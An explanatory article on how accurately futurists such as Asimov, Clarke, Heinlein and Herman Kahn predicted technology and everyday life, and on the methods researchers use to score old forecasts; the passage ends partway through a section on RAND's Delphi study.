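# How Accurate Were Popular Futurists on Automation and Everyday Life?

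## What makes a prediction about the future scorable?

A futurist is anyone, professional or not, who publishes claims about life or technology years or decades ahead. Since the 1930s futurists have told the public what machines would do, how long people would work and what their homes would be like, and many of the dates they named have now passed. Several researchers have counted how many of these predictions came true, and their results range from under a tenth to about half. Some of that spread reflects real differences between futurists, but much of it comes from how the researchers counted.

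The futurists come from different trades. Science-fiction writers such as Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein also wrote essays and gave interviews about the real future. Think-tank analysts forecast for governments and other clients. One of them, Herman Kahn, co-founded the Hudson Institute and wrote *The Year 2000* (1967) with Anthony Wiener. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) ranks the book among the most respected works of professional futurism in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Bestselling futurists, such as Alvin Toffler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, reach a mass audience through books and talks. Corporate planners forecast to decide which products to develop and which factories to build. Working engineers write about their own field, which they usually know well.

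### Famous hits and famous blunders

Arguments about futurists mostly rely on examples. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observed that writers list a few old forecasts that look prescient to defend long-range forecasting, or a few that failed badly to cast doubt on it. Such lists don't prove much, because the reader never learns how many predictions the writer had to choose from. If a thousand people each publish one guess with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, about ten will be right, and journalists will remember those ten. Likewise, a careful forecaster who publishes hundreds of claims will get a few badly wrong. Forecasts can also gain a reputation for accuracy without a known quantitative assessment. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, noted that the press of 2014 widely described Asimov's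 1964 forecast about that year as highly accurate, but that they knew of no such assessment behind the praise.

A famous correct prediction may also have taken less foresight than it now seems to. Admirers of Kurzweil often cite his 1990 prediction that portable computers would become gateways to international networks of libraries and information services. John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), pointed out that the French state had been handing out free terminals for its Minitel network since 1981, and that almost three million were in use by 1987. People used Minitel to look up phone numbers, buy train tickets and exchange messages with strangers. Kurzweil was right, but the anecdote doesn't show how much credit he deserves.

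One remedy is to choose futurists for a reason unrelated to their successful predictions. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, wanted to know how seriously to take forecasts about advanced AI. He remembered that people speak of a "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for the names and used the three he found. The research firm Arb then scored the predictions in their nonfiction.

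### From a sentence to a score

Suppose a magazine writer predicted in 1970, "By 2000 most families will see one another on the telephone, and hardly anyone will write letters." Real predictions are often hard to score in the same ways as this one.

The scorer first has to decide which texts to collect. The writer may have repeated the telephone claim in a 1985 newspaper column and given it until 2020 to come true, and a scorer who reads only the magazine will miss that more successful version. Arb left out fiction, while Kott and Perconti, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory who tested forecasts made in the 1990s about the weapons of 2020, took some of those forecasts from an adventure novel.

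The scorer next extracts the claims. The invented sentence contains one claim or two, and if the scorer keeps it whole, it counts as wrong when either half fails. Extraction can give different counts from the same text. Spicer (2025), in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, had a language model extract the predictions from a single newspaper article by Asimov. The model returned anywhere from 6 to 17 on different runs, although he had fixed the settings that normally make its answers vary. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), whereas Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the same book into 172 statements. Scorers also edit the wording. Kott and Perconti removed phrases such as "growing role of information" as too vague to assess, and where a forecaster had written that a technology might arrive if research went well, they deleted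 the condition and scored the claim that it would arrive. This makes the forecast easier to score but more confident than its author was.

The scorer then fixes the date. The *horizon* of a prediction is the number of years between making it and the date it is about, so the invented sentence has a horizon of 30 years. Suppose most families first made video calls in 2013. The telephone claim is then false on its stated date, and would still be false with the two years of grace that Armstrong allowed Kurzweil. Fye and colleagues, in a 2013 study that Kott and Perconti describe, accepted any event that fell within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. For the invented sentence that means 1991 to 2009, which is still too early. If the writer had published the same words in 1950, the margin would have been 15 years instead of 9, and the claim would have passed. Many old predictions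 have no date, and for these Arb generally used the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

The author did not specify whether the prediction concerns American families or all families, or whether they must use the picture telephone regularly or merely own one, so the outcome is hard to judge. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020 and in any technologically developed country, a working prototype had passed its tests, a firm offered it for sale, or somebody was operating it, even as an experiment. By that standard the telephone claim was true in 2000, because firms had been selling picture telephones for years. The standard suits weapons, which armies often do not field until a war makes them necessary. It suits predictions about home life poorly, because the interesting claim is usually that most people will use a technology.

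Armstrong, who recruited volunteers online to grade Kurzweil's predictions, gave them stricter instructions. They were to work out what a word like "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt, and ask whether someone who believed the prediction at the time could have profited from it. A *strict reading* is the most demanding approach. The scorer judges the prediction exactly as worded and requires every part, including the date, to be correct. The invented sentence fails a strict reading even if nobody was still writing letters in 2000.

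Judges who share a set of instructions may still differ. Kott and Perconti had ten senior Army scientists make 637 assessments of 81 statements, on a scale from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". Six of the seven judges whose marks they print gave 0.5 to the statement that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, and one gave it 0. In such cases Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than an average, and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the field best. This is sensible but leaves a good deal to their discretion.

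Some scorers also rate *difficulty*, which is how far a prediction departed from what informed people already expected when the author made it. Arb used a five-point scale, from 1 for things "already generally known", through 3 for speculation in line with a trend, to 5 for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. Armstrong told his volunteers to ignore difficulty, so "Computers will get faster" would count as a true prediction like any other. Either policy is defensible, but a hit rate under Armstrong's rule will overstate the foresight of a futurist who mixes safe remarks with bold ones.

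### Verdicts and hit rates

Five verdicts cover the possible outcomes. The examples in the table take the telephone half of the invented sentence by itself.

| Verdict | Meaning | What would earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | The claim came true in full by its date | Most families were making video calls in 2000 |
| Late | The claim came true, but after its date | Most families were first doing so in 2013 |
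| Near miss | The claim came partly true | A third of families were doing so in 2000 |
| Miss | The claim did not come true | Video calls never spread beyond offices |
| Cannot be judged | The wording is too vague, or nobody recorded the outcome | The writer had promised only that telephones would bring families "closer" |

The *hit rate* is the share of judged predictions that came true, and it means little unless the reader knows what is in the denominator. Suppose a futurist made twenty claims, of which 6 came true, 2 came true late, 4 were near misses, 5 were wrong and 3 cannot be judged. The hit rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%, if every claim counts, and 6 out of 17, or 35%, without the 3 that cannot be judged. Karnofsky divides correct predictions by correct plus incorrect ones, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses, which here gives 6 out of 13, or 46%. A scorer who also counts the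 2 late predictions as correct rather than incorrect gets 8 out of 13, or 62%.

### Skill and confidence

Even with its denominator stated, a rate of 46% could be excellent or poor. Judging it requires a *baseline*, a simple rival forecast such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues". Muehlhauser suggests a poll of educated people taken at the time of the original forecast, or a straight-line *extrapolation*, which extends a past trend into the future. If a question has a fixed set of answers, the baseline can be pure chance. Philip Tetlock, who tested experts' political forecasts, could compare them with a dart-throwing chimpanzee, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question and a third of the time on a question with three options. Chance can't be calculated for a prediction such as "hardly anyone will write letters", which has no fixed set of alternatives.

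Predicting "nothing changes" might not beat most futurists. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared American predictions from those fifty years with what followed and found that less than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions that the status quo would continue did not do significantly better or worse than predictions of change. This is only indirect evidence, because he was comparing claims about different things, not rival answers to the same question.

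*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and results: claims that someone makes with 90% confidence should come true 90% of the time. Weather forecasters took this up early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain and found that when the forecast probability was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. In the same paper he proposed the measure that now bears his name. In its common modern form the Brier score is

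B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecaster who twice announces a 70% chance of rain:

- It rains on Monday: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- Tuesday stays dry: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so the score over both days is 0.29.

Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25 whether or not it rains. Brier's original version also adds the squared error for "no rain", which doubles every figure. On that doubled scale, his ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a forecaster who said 30% every time, the share of occasions on which it rained. Comparing forecasts with a baseline therefore takes almost no extra work.

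The Brier score doesn't help with most old predictions, because they include no probabilities. If a scorer treats every flat assertion as a claim of 100% confidence, each hit contributes 0 and each miss contributes 1, so the score is just the share of misses. Spicer therefore calls the measure inappropriate for texts like Asimov's. Think tanks also often wrote *scenarios*, which are detailed stories of one possible future, written to prepare for it and not necessarily to predict it. Kahn and Wiener warned that even the likeliest of their projections might have a chance well below one in a hundred, so a scorer who marks such a projection as a failed prediction has misread it.

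### Muehlhauser's seven difficulties

Muehlhauser did his research for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (since renamed Coefficient Giving) that wanted to know how much it could rely on forecasts looking ten or more years ahead. He found only a few studies that had scored large collections of old forecasts, and commissioned another from researchers whose earlier method he thought unusually transparent. He concluded, for seven reasons, that it was hard to learn much of value from any of these studies.

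1. Vague wording. Anyone can check a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is another matter, since a chess computer might or might not qualify.
2. Missing outcome data. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The checkers found two sources, which disagreed substantially, and one of them counted from age 15.
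3. No stated confidence. Futurists write "likely" or "possibly", if they write anything of the kind, and readers take such words to mean very different probabilities.
4. No baseline. Hardly anyone polled informed people at the time, so the difficulty of the forecasts is guesswork.
5. Weak incentives. Many exercises had no plan for checking the results, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the forecasters nor their funders ever went back to the best-known ones.
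6. Few studies able to isolate causes. If one group of forecasters beats another, the reason may be its method, its subject or its luck, and without random assignment to methods it is hard to say which.
7. Doubtful comparability. Past forecasters answered different kinds of question from those a grant-maker faces, and had different training. Tetlock's tournaments avoid most of the other six problems, but in the larger and later of them most forecasts looked only one to six months ahead.

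Forecasters can deal with vagueness by naming a judge in advance. Muehlhauser gives the example of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether certain inventors would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people were to decide, and if they disagreed, three named physicists would vote. This is often too expensive, and it can't be used for predictions in a book from 1964.

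How much the seven difficulties matter depends on the question. Clear wording and surviving records are enough to establish whether a claim came true. Crediting a futurist with foresight also requires some idea of the baseline, and explaining why one futurist did better than another requires much more. Karnofsky accepts that there is no clear quantitative benchmark, but thinks readers can look at the predictions, consider how hard they must have been, and make a judgement call. That seems fair for deciding whether futurists were hopeless, but it helps much less in ranking two whose hit rates differ by ten percentage points.

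## How accurate were Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein?

Karnofsky's study responded to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future and warned against picking only those famous for having been right. In 2022 Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb to investigate the question. He wanted people who had predicted something like advances in AI, had probably given it some thought, and were not famous for their forecasts. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein qualified because they were known for their stories.

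Karnofsky describes the three as neither professional nor specialised forecasters. That understates Clarke's expertise, at least in communications. NASA's *Arthur C. Clarke* describes him as an engineer and scientist as well as a novelist, and he was the first to propose communications satellites.

### How Arb built its data

Arb collected all the nonfiction books, essays and interviews by the three men that it could find in digital form. These came to 475 files, about a third of the total, and collecting them took five of the project's roughly eight person-weeks. People are more likely to put an old essay online if it now looks prescient, so this sample may make the three men look more accurate than they were.

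Leech and Yagudin searched the files with pattern-matching software and by hand, and dropped any prediction that had no bearing on technology. They and their contractors, some of whom they hired through the online marketplace MTurk, then recorded four things about each claim:

- Correctness: 2 for unambiguously right, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, 0 for unambiguously wrong.
- Category: whether the claim concerned what technology could do, how technology and the economy would interact, or how technology and culture would. Karnofsky thought the first category the most relevant to forecasts about AI.
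- Difficulty, from 1 (easiest) to 5.
- Horizon, in years.

Judging an undated prediction by the author's average time horizon can be harsh. In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke wrote that the time "will certainly come" when surgeons can operate on patients a world away, but he gave no date. His dated predictions looked about 37 years ahead on average, so Arb dated this one to 1997. Arb scored it 0, noting "Rare and dodgy". A more lenient scorer might have called it late, or not yet due.

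Arb also combined the four entries into a single number. In its data file, the score of each claim is

score = (correctness ÷ 2) × (difficulty ÷ 5) × relevance × log₁₀(horizon in years)

where relevance is 1 for technology alone, 0.66 for technology and the economy, and 0.33 for technology and culture. For example, a 1986 book published under Clarke's name predicted conference microphones that can tell a voice from a cough and adjust the volume. Arb judged this correct, with a difficulty of 3 and a horizon of 33 years, so it earns 1 × 0.6 × 1 × 1.52 = 0.91. Because of the logarithm, a correct claim about the world 100 years ahead earns only twice as much as an equally difficult one about the world 10 years ahead.

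The file also labels some claims "impressive" and others "embarrassing". The standard for "impressive" is low, since a correct claim about technology alone can qualify at difficulty 2, which on Arb's scale means that experts already agreed.

### The results

Karnofsky published results only for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, which excluded very few predictions. The hit rates in the table below leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. "Difficult" means 4 or 5 on Arb's scale.

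| Author | Predictions | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | All | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| | Technology alone | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% |
| | Difficult | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% |
| | Difficult, technology alone, dated | 5 | 1 | 4 | 83% |
| Clarke | All | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| | Technology alone | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% |
| | Difficult | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% |
| | Difficult, technology alone, dated | 6 | 5 | 2 | 55% |
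| Heinlein | All | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |
| | Technology alone | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% |
| | Difficult | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% |
| | Difficult, technology alone, dated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The ambiguous cases matter most for Asimov, because they make up a fifth of his total. If they count as wrong, his overall accuracy rate falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40%, and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%.

All three men predicted what technology could do more accurately than how people would use it. On predictions that involved the economy or culture, Asimov was right 32% of the time, Clarke 40% and Heinlein 19%. These figures come from subtracting the technology-only rows from the totals.

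The strictest category contains only ten predictions by Asimov, thirteen by Clarke and two by Heinlein, too few to rank them. Asimov's 83% depends on six verdicts, and reversing one of his hits would cut it to 67%. Such changes do happen, since Arb pays critics five dollars for each cell they get corrected. While Karnofsky was writing his post, Arb lowered the difficulty of one of Clarke's best-known predictions to 3, which removed it from the category. Karnofsky disagreed. When Spicer had his language model rescore the Asimov article, it gave the same verdict as Arb on seven of ten matched predictions.

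Together, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein got 171 of 389 judged predictions right (44%). Clarke made seven in ten of these predictions, so the combined figure mostly reflects his record. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) described the three as not great but not terrible.

### The book that Clarke mostly didn't write

Some of the predictions Arb lists under Clarke are not his. They come from the 1986 book *Arthur C. Clarke's July 20, 2019: Life in the 21st Century*, which 36 of the first 41 claims in Arb's file for Clarke quote. Arb sorted the file by the wording of the claims, which groups quotations from the same book, so the share across the whole file is probably lower. But those 36 alone are about a tenth of all the claims listed under him.

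Clarke supplied the idea, introduction and epilogue for *Arthur C. Clarke's July 20, 2019* and commented on other people's chapters. According to Aima (2013), thirteen writers produced the chapters, and the publisher thanked them only in the acknowledgements. T. A. Heppenheimer, who worked in aerospace engineering and planetary science, wrote three chapters, on transport, space and war, and Douglas Colligan wrote about robots. When a trade magazine reviewed the book favourably, Clarke protested that the review "gives the unwary reader the impression that I am the sole author".

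In its file, Arb nevertheless credits everything in the book to Clarke. One sentence, which Colligan most likely wrote, says that the descendants of factory robots will work as undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters, nuclear plant inspectors, "cybernetic companions" and astronauts. Arb split it into separate claims and scored the first five jobs as four hits and one miss for Clarke.

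The book also fits badly into a study meant to exclude fiction, because several chapters are stories about invented people on a day in 2019. Arb counted a character named Halley Archer beginning "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002 as a wrong prediction. It took another from a comparison between unstable atoms and teenagers in stolen "stratocruisers", which it understood to mean flying cars. In his introduction, quoted in SFFWorld's *Arthur C Clarke’s July 20th 2019* (2019), Clarke calls the book an inquiry into the limits of the possible and not a prediction. By that description, its chapters are closer to scenarios than to forecasts.

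Leaving the book out would probably not change Clarke's hit rate much. Arb judged 18 of its 36 claims right, 12 wrong and 6 ambiguous, a hit rate of 60% excluding the ambiguous ones. Thirty-four of the claims have a horizon of 30 years or more, and removing these from Karnofsky's totals lowers Clarke's rate from 47% to 45%. Other claims in the file could move it further in either direction. Clarke's rows currently mix his own claims with his contributors'.

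### Communication

Asimov's most famous predictions come from *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014* (Asimov, 1964), an essay he wrote for the New York Times after visiting the 1964 World's Fair. He predicted that people would see as well as hear whoever they telephoned, and would also use the screen "for studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books". By 2014 hundreds of millions of people did all of this on their phones, so the prediction holds up even when read strictly. Karnofsky thought it would have been impressive even if made in 2004. Asimov also correctly expected satellites to let callers dial any spot on Earth directly, including the weather stations of Antarctica.

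Asimov was less accurate about the network that would carry calls. He thought they would travel on laser beams, which engineers on Earth would have to lead through plastic pipes, a problem they would "still be playing with" in 2014. Optical fibres, thin strands that carry laser light, were the backbone of the world's telephone and internet traffic long before then. He picked the right technology but was too pessimistic about its date, so a strict scorer would mark the claim as a miss.

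Clarke's best-known prediction comes from a BBC broadcast the same year. He said that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, and that "perhaps only 50 years from now" someone living in Bali or Tahiti might run a business "just as well as he could from London" (transcribed in Dawson, *How Arthur C. Clarke almost 50 years ago accurately predicted our world*). Fortune (2024) reported that the Stanford economist Nick Bloom, who studies working from home, had praised the broadcast's accuracy.

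Clarke's claim about contact clearly came true. Whether his claim about business did depends on how it is interpreted. Karnofsky took it to mean that someone could make a business call from Bali, and agreed with Arb that it came true. But Clarke wrote "just as well", which is a higher standard than being able to make a call. By 2014 a programmer with a laptop could have met that standard, but many managers could not.

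Clarke also told the BBC audience that surgeons in Edinburgh might one day operate on patients in New Zealand, that people would stop commuting, and that the city's traditional role as a meeting place would no longer make sense. Surgeons have operated remotely, but rarely, and cities are still meeting places. Quoting only his lines about Bali leaves out these less accurate predictions.

Clarke had argued for much of this before the broadcast. In *The Social Consequences of the Communications Satellites*, Clarke (1962) predicted "instant mail without mailmen" and cheap long-distance calls. Both arrived, although undersea cables came to carry far more of the traffic than the satellites he had in mind.

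Heinlein's best prediction also concerns the telephone. His list of nineteen predictions for the year 2000, printed in *Galaxy* magazine in 1952 and reproduced in Gizmodo's *Robert Heinlein’s predictions for the Year 2000 (from 1952)*, included a personal telephone small enough to carry in a handbag, which existed by 2000. He also predicted that the house telephone would record messages, answer simple inquiries and transmit pictures. Answering machines were common by 2000 but video calls at home were not, so this prediction was only partly right.

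### Transport

Asimov predicted that vehicles would increasingly travel above the road, lifted "a foot or two off the ground" by jets of compressed air. They could then use a level lawn as easily as a pavement and cross rivers without bridges. Visitors to the fair could ride in a boat that rose out of the water on four stilts, which he called a stop-gap and expected air jets to replace by 2014. Cars still run on wheels, and this was Asimov's only wrong prediction in Arb's strictest category.

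A later prediction in the essay was much more accurate. Asimov wrote that "much effort" would go into designing vehicles with "robot-brains", which would drive to a chosen destination without a human at the controls. By 2014 Google and several carmakers were testing such cars on public roads, but nobody could yet buy one. Asimov had predicted only that people would be working hard on the problem. That was easier to get right than a prediction that driverless cars would fill the streets, but it also described 2014 more accurately.

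In his 1952 list, Heinlein predicted that travellers would commonly move at a thousand miles an hour for a cent a mile, and make shorter trips in subway tubes emptied of air. Ordinary airliners in 2000 flew at little more than half that speed. Only Concorde flew faster, and its fares were among the highest in the world. No city had a subway that ran in airless tubes. Heinlein came closer in predicting that a continent-wide radar network and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Radar and computers did guide airliners by 2000, but human controllers still gave the instructions.

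The 1986 book makes the same mistake about speed as Heinlein, with ordinary passengers flying at twice the speed of sound in 2019. Heppenheimer wrote its transport chapter, so this error is probably his. In *Profiles of the Future*, which Clarke did write, he noted that aircraft carried less than 0.1% of freight and suggested that they might eventually carry even the bulkiest cargoes. Arb paraphrased this as "100% air freight", set a deadline of 2020, and marked it wrong. Ships still carry most world trade, but Clarke had written only that this shift to air might happen one day.

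### Space

In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, "though a manned expedition will be in the works". The first half was right, at a time when the Moon programme was under way and many enthusiasts expected more. The second half is harder to judge, because in 2014 NASA hoped to send people to Mars in the 2030s but had no approved mission. Karnofsky counted the whole sentence as correct. Asimov also described telephone calls to colonies on the Moon, which do not exist, though he gave the correct round-trip signal delay of 2.5 seconds.

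Clarke correctly predicted in 1950 that the first craft to survey the planets would be unmanned, carry television equipment and not try to land. Probes flew past Venus and Mars in the 1960s. Karnofsky did not find this prediction very bold, and thought that many of Clarke's other hits also predicted that progress would not be too exciting. In 1949 Clarke had been more ambitious, writing of robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983, but by then only the two American Viking landers had worked there for any length of time.

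In his list of predictions, Heinlein expected that by 2000 people would have explored the solar system, found intelligent life on Mars and started building the first ship for the nearest star. None of these predictions came true. He returned to the list twice, and Wright (2007) reprints the notes he added in *Robert Heinlein’s Famous Predictions*. In 1966 Heinlein wrote flatly that space travel would be cheap by the end of the century. In 1980 he wrote that there *could* be self-supporting colonies in orbit and a permanent Moon base by 2000, but that the American space programme would most likely continue to dwindle. The 1980 forecast was more accurate, and it looked only 20 years ahead.

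### What separates Asimov's hits from Heinlein's

Heinlein introduced his list with the remark that "cautious predictions are sure to be wrong", and his overall hit rate is 13 percentage points below Asimov's. With samples of 52 and 60 judged predictions, the gap could be due to luck. The table below splits the totals by difficulty, which is more revealing. Each cell gives the number of right predictions out of those that Arb judged right or wrong.

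| Author | Difficult predictions | All other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 10 of 21 (48%) | 13 of 31 (42%) |
| Clarke | 14 of 24 (58%) | 115 of 253 (45%) |
| Heinlein | 1 of 17 (6%) | 18 of 43 (42%) |

Asimov and Heinlein had the same hit rate on the easier predictions and differed only on the difficult ones. If they had been equally good at those, a gap this wide would occur by chance about one time in a hundred, or somewhat more often if claims from the same essay tend to be right or wrong together. Ten of Asimov's 23 hits were difficult predictions, compared with one of Heinlein's 19.

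Wording is part of the explanation. Asimov often predicted how far a technology would have progressed by 2014. He said, for example, that designers would be working on cars with robot brains and that a Mars mission would still be in preparation. Heinlein tended to say that a problem would be solved. His correct predictions include several that something would not happen, such as time travel, which Karnofsky considered too obvious to earn much credit. Heinlein also predicted both outcomes on at least one question, which guaranteed that one prediction would be right. In his 1952 list he wrote that medicine would conquer the common cold, but elsewhere he wrote that people would probably still be looking for a cure.

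Space also made up much more of Heinlein's forecast. His list opens with interplanetary travel and includes several later items on space, and these predictions failed together when governments stopped paying for rapid expansion after the Moon landings. Asimov shared some of that optimism, but his essay covers more subjects, so a mistake about the Moon lowered his overall accuracy less.

Asimov may deserve less credit for foresight than the difficulty ratings of his predictions imply. Vice noted that NPR had called his forecasts "right on" and Business Insider had called them "spot on", but Gizmodo's *Asimov’s 2014 Predictions Were Shockingly Conservative For 1964* argued that popular futurism had already promised everything in the essay. Asimov's own text partly supports this, because he describes the General Motors, IBM and General Electric pavilions and then imagines what they might show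 50 years later. Scientific American pointed out that he also missed the internet. But he still had to choose among existing ideas, which included hovering cars as well as telephone screens, and he chose correctly on about half of the difficult claims.

Hindsight may also have skewed the difficulty ratings. Asimov and Clarke did better on difficult predictions than on easy ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Arb's raters already knew what had happened, and a detailed claim looks more prescient once it has come true. This is less of a concern for Heinlein's failures, since his 1952 prediction that a ship for the nearest star would be under construction was unlikely even then. Dan Luu, who has reviewed well-known futurists himself, disputes the scoring more broadly.

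## How accurate were the think tanks and expert panels?

Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein made their predictions alongside writing fiction. Herman Kahn forecast for a living. He had a staff of at least 80 at the Hudson Institute and had previously worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, the US Air Force's original research organisation. Other forecasters at RAND and in the Japanese government questioned dozens or even thousands of specialists at a time. If money, training and method improve long-range forecasts, these forecasters should have been more accurate than the three novelists.

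### *The Year 2000* and its hundred innovations

In October 1965 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up the thirty-member Commission on the Year 2000, chaired by the sociologist Daniel Bell. The members asked Kahn, who was one of them, to compile likely and possible developments as a basis for discussion. He and Anthony Wiener assembled their book from five years of work at the Hudson Institute. They also wrote an article for *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the commission's issue of the Academy's journal, *Daedalus*. In the next article, Fred Charles Iklé asked whether anybody could evaluate social predictions.

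Most of the book is about whole societies, including how fast they would grow and how many hours people would work. Its main tool is the *surprise-free projection*, in which an analyst extends current trends as intelligently as present knowledge allows and assumes that no great crisis interrupts them. Kahn and Wiener did not expect such a future to arrive, because they thought the most surprising thing that could happen over twenty or thirty years might be an absence of surprises. They called the projected futures Standard Worlds and altered them slightly to make Canonical Variations, so that policymakers would have something definite to disagree with.

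They therefore denied trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but they also sorted specific technologies by likelihood. They listed 100 innovations as "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century", another 25 as less likely but important, and 10 radical possibilities that they did not believe anyone would achieve by 2000. The hundred included pocket telephones, home computers, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Muehlhauser applies the denial to the grand projections and treats the list of 100 as a set of forecasts. That seems right, because sorting technologies by their chance of arriving before a given date is forecasting.

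### Albright's eight judges

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate the hundred items independently. They used a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that came true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

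An item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This cutoff could be harsh. If seven judges rated an item "Okay" and the eighth rated it "Not Yet", it averaged 2.125 and failed. An item that split the panel evenly between "Bingo" and "Not Yet" averaged exactly 2 and passed. Muehlhauser notes that averaging such ranks is technically improper but doubts that it changes the broad result.

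By this rule about 45% of the items were accurate. These were the best and worst, in shortened form:

| Best-rated items | Worst-rated items |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power |
| Direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers | Cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
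| Many uses for lasers, from measuring to welding | Human hibernation for hours or days |

The judges disagreed widely about how many of the innovations had occurred. They came close to consensus on plainly worded items, such as the satellite broadcasts, and disagreed most about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit or acquiring physical skills.

Albright also divided the list into nine fields: computers and communication, infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80% of the computing and communication items were accurate, while no other field exceeded about 50%. He attributed the difference to steady gains in computing power and falling costs, which were already apparent in 1967. Discussing the same list, the economist John Kay argued that anyone in 1966 who projected the recent pace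 of change in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated change only in electronics.

Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, suspected that Albright's panel had been too severe, so he later regraded every item on the list, using a strict standard. He found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close. His result was close to the panel's, which is somewhat reassuring because he had a professional interest in a higher figure. Kalevi Rantanen (2007) thought some of the forecasts were incredibly accurate but counted only about 20 innovations that had happened.

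### How sure were Kahn and Wiener?

Kahn and Wiener thought most of these items were likely, so the 45% score is less respectable than it would be for long shots. For each item, they wrote, "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and usually long before. They added, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates."

Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. If so, they were much too confident. In the calibration research he cites, untrained people who claimed to be 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions were right 70% to 80% of the time.

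He also considers a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener agreed only that 90 to 95 of the items had "a great likelihood" of success, and meant by that a probability between 65% and 90%. They would then have expected between 59 hits (90 × 0.65) and 86 (95 × 0.9), plus a few from the items they doubted. They would still have been overconfident, though less severely.

Muehlhauser rejects the milder reading because of how they described the 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". The argument runs as follows:

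- An even-money bet has odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%.
- A factor of five in one direction gives odds of 1 to 5, a probability of 1 ÷ 6, or 16.7%.
- A factor of five in the other direction gives odds of 5 to 1, a probability of 5 ÷ 6, or 83.3%.
- If each of the 100 "very likely" items was more likely than any of the 25, each had a probability above 83.3%, and Kahn and Wiener should have expected more than 83 hits.

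The last step assumes that every item among the hundred was considered more likely than every item among the 25. Kahn and Wiener wrote only that success was "substantially less likely" for the 25, which could mean less likely on average. The hundred might then have averaged, say, 75%, with some items below the most likely of the 25. Even a minimum of 83% for the hundred fits the upper end of the milder reading, so the argument doesn't establish an expectation of 90 to 95%.

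Kahn and Wiener's forecasts hold up only if we accept the milder reading and also count near misses. Together, the items that had clearly occurred and those Hines thought were close total 74, which is within the milder reading's range. But Kahn and Wiener had written that most of the innovations would arrive long before 2000, so there is little reason to credit them for near misses. Muehlhauser seems right that they were overconfident, though how overconfident depends on the reading.

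### The Delphi method and RAND's 1964 study

Kahn's old employer had already tried to get forecasts from groups. In Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, RAND published the results of an early large exercise using the *Delphi method*, in which organisers poll experts repeatedly and anonymously. Suppose the organisers want to know when a vaccine will exist. They proceed like this:

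1. Each expert names a year, without meeting the others.
2. The organisers summarise the answers, for example by giving the median year and the range that contains the middle half of the answers.
3. The experts see the summary and answer again, and many move towards the majority.
4. The organisers repeat this until the answers settle, and report the final median.

Anonymity stops a loud or eminent member from dominating the panel. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) cites evidence that forecasts experts reach by discussion are markedly less accurate than the average of their separate forecasts.

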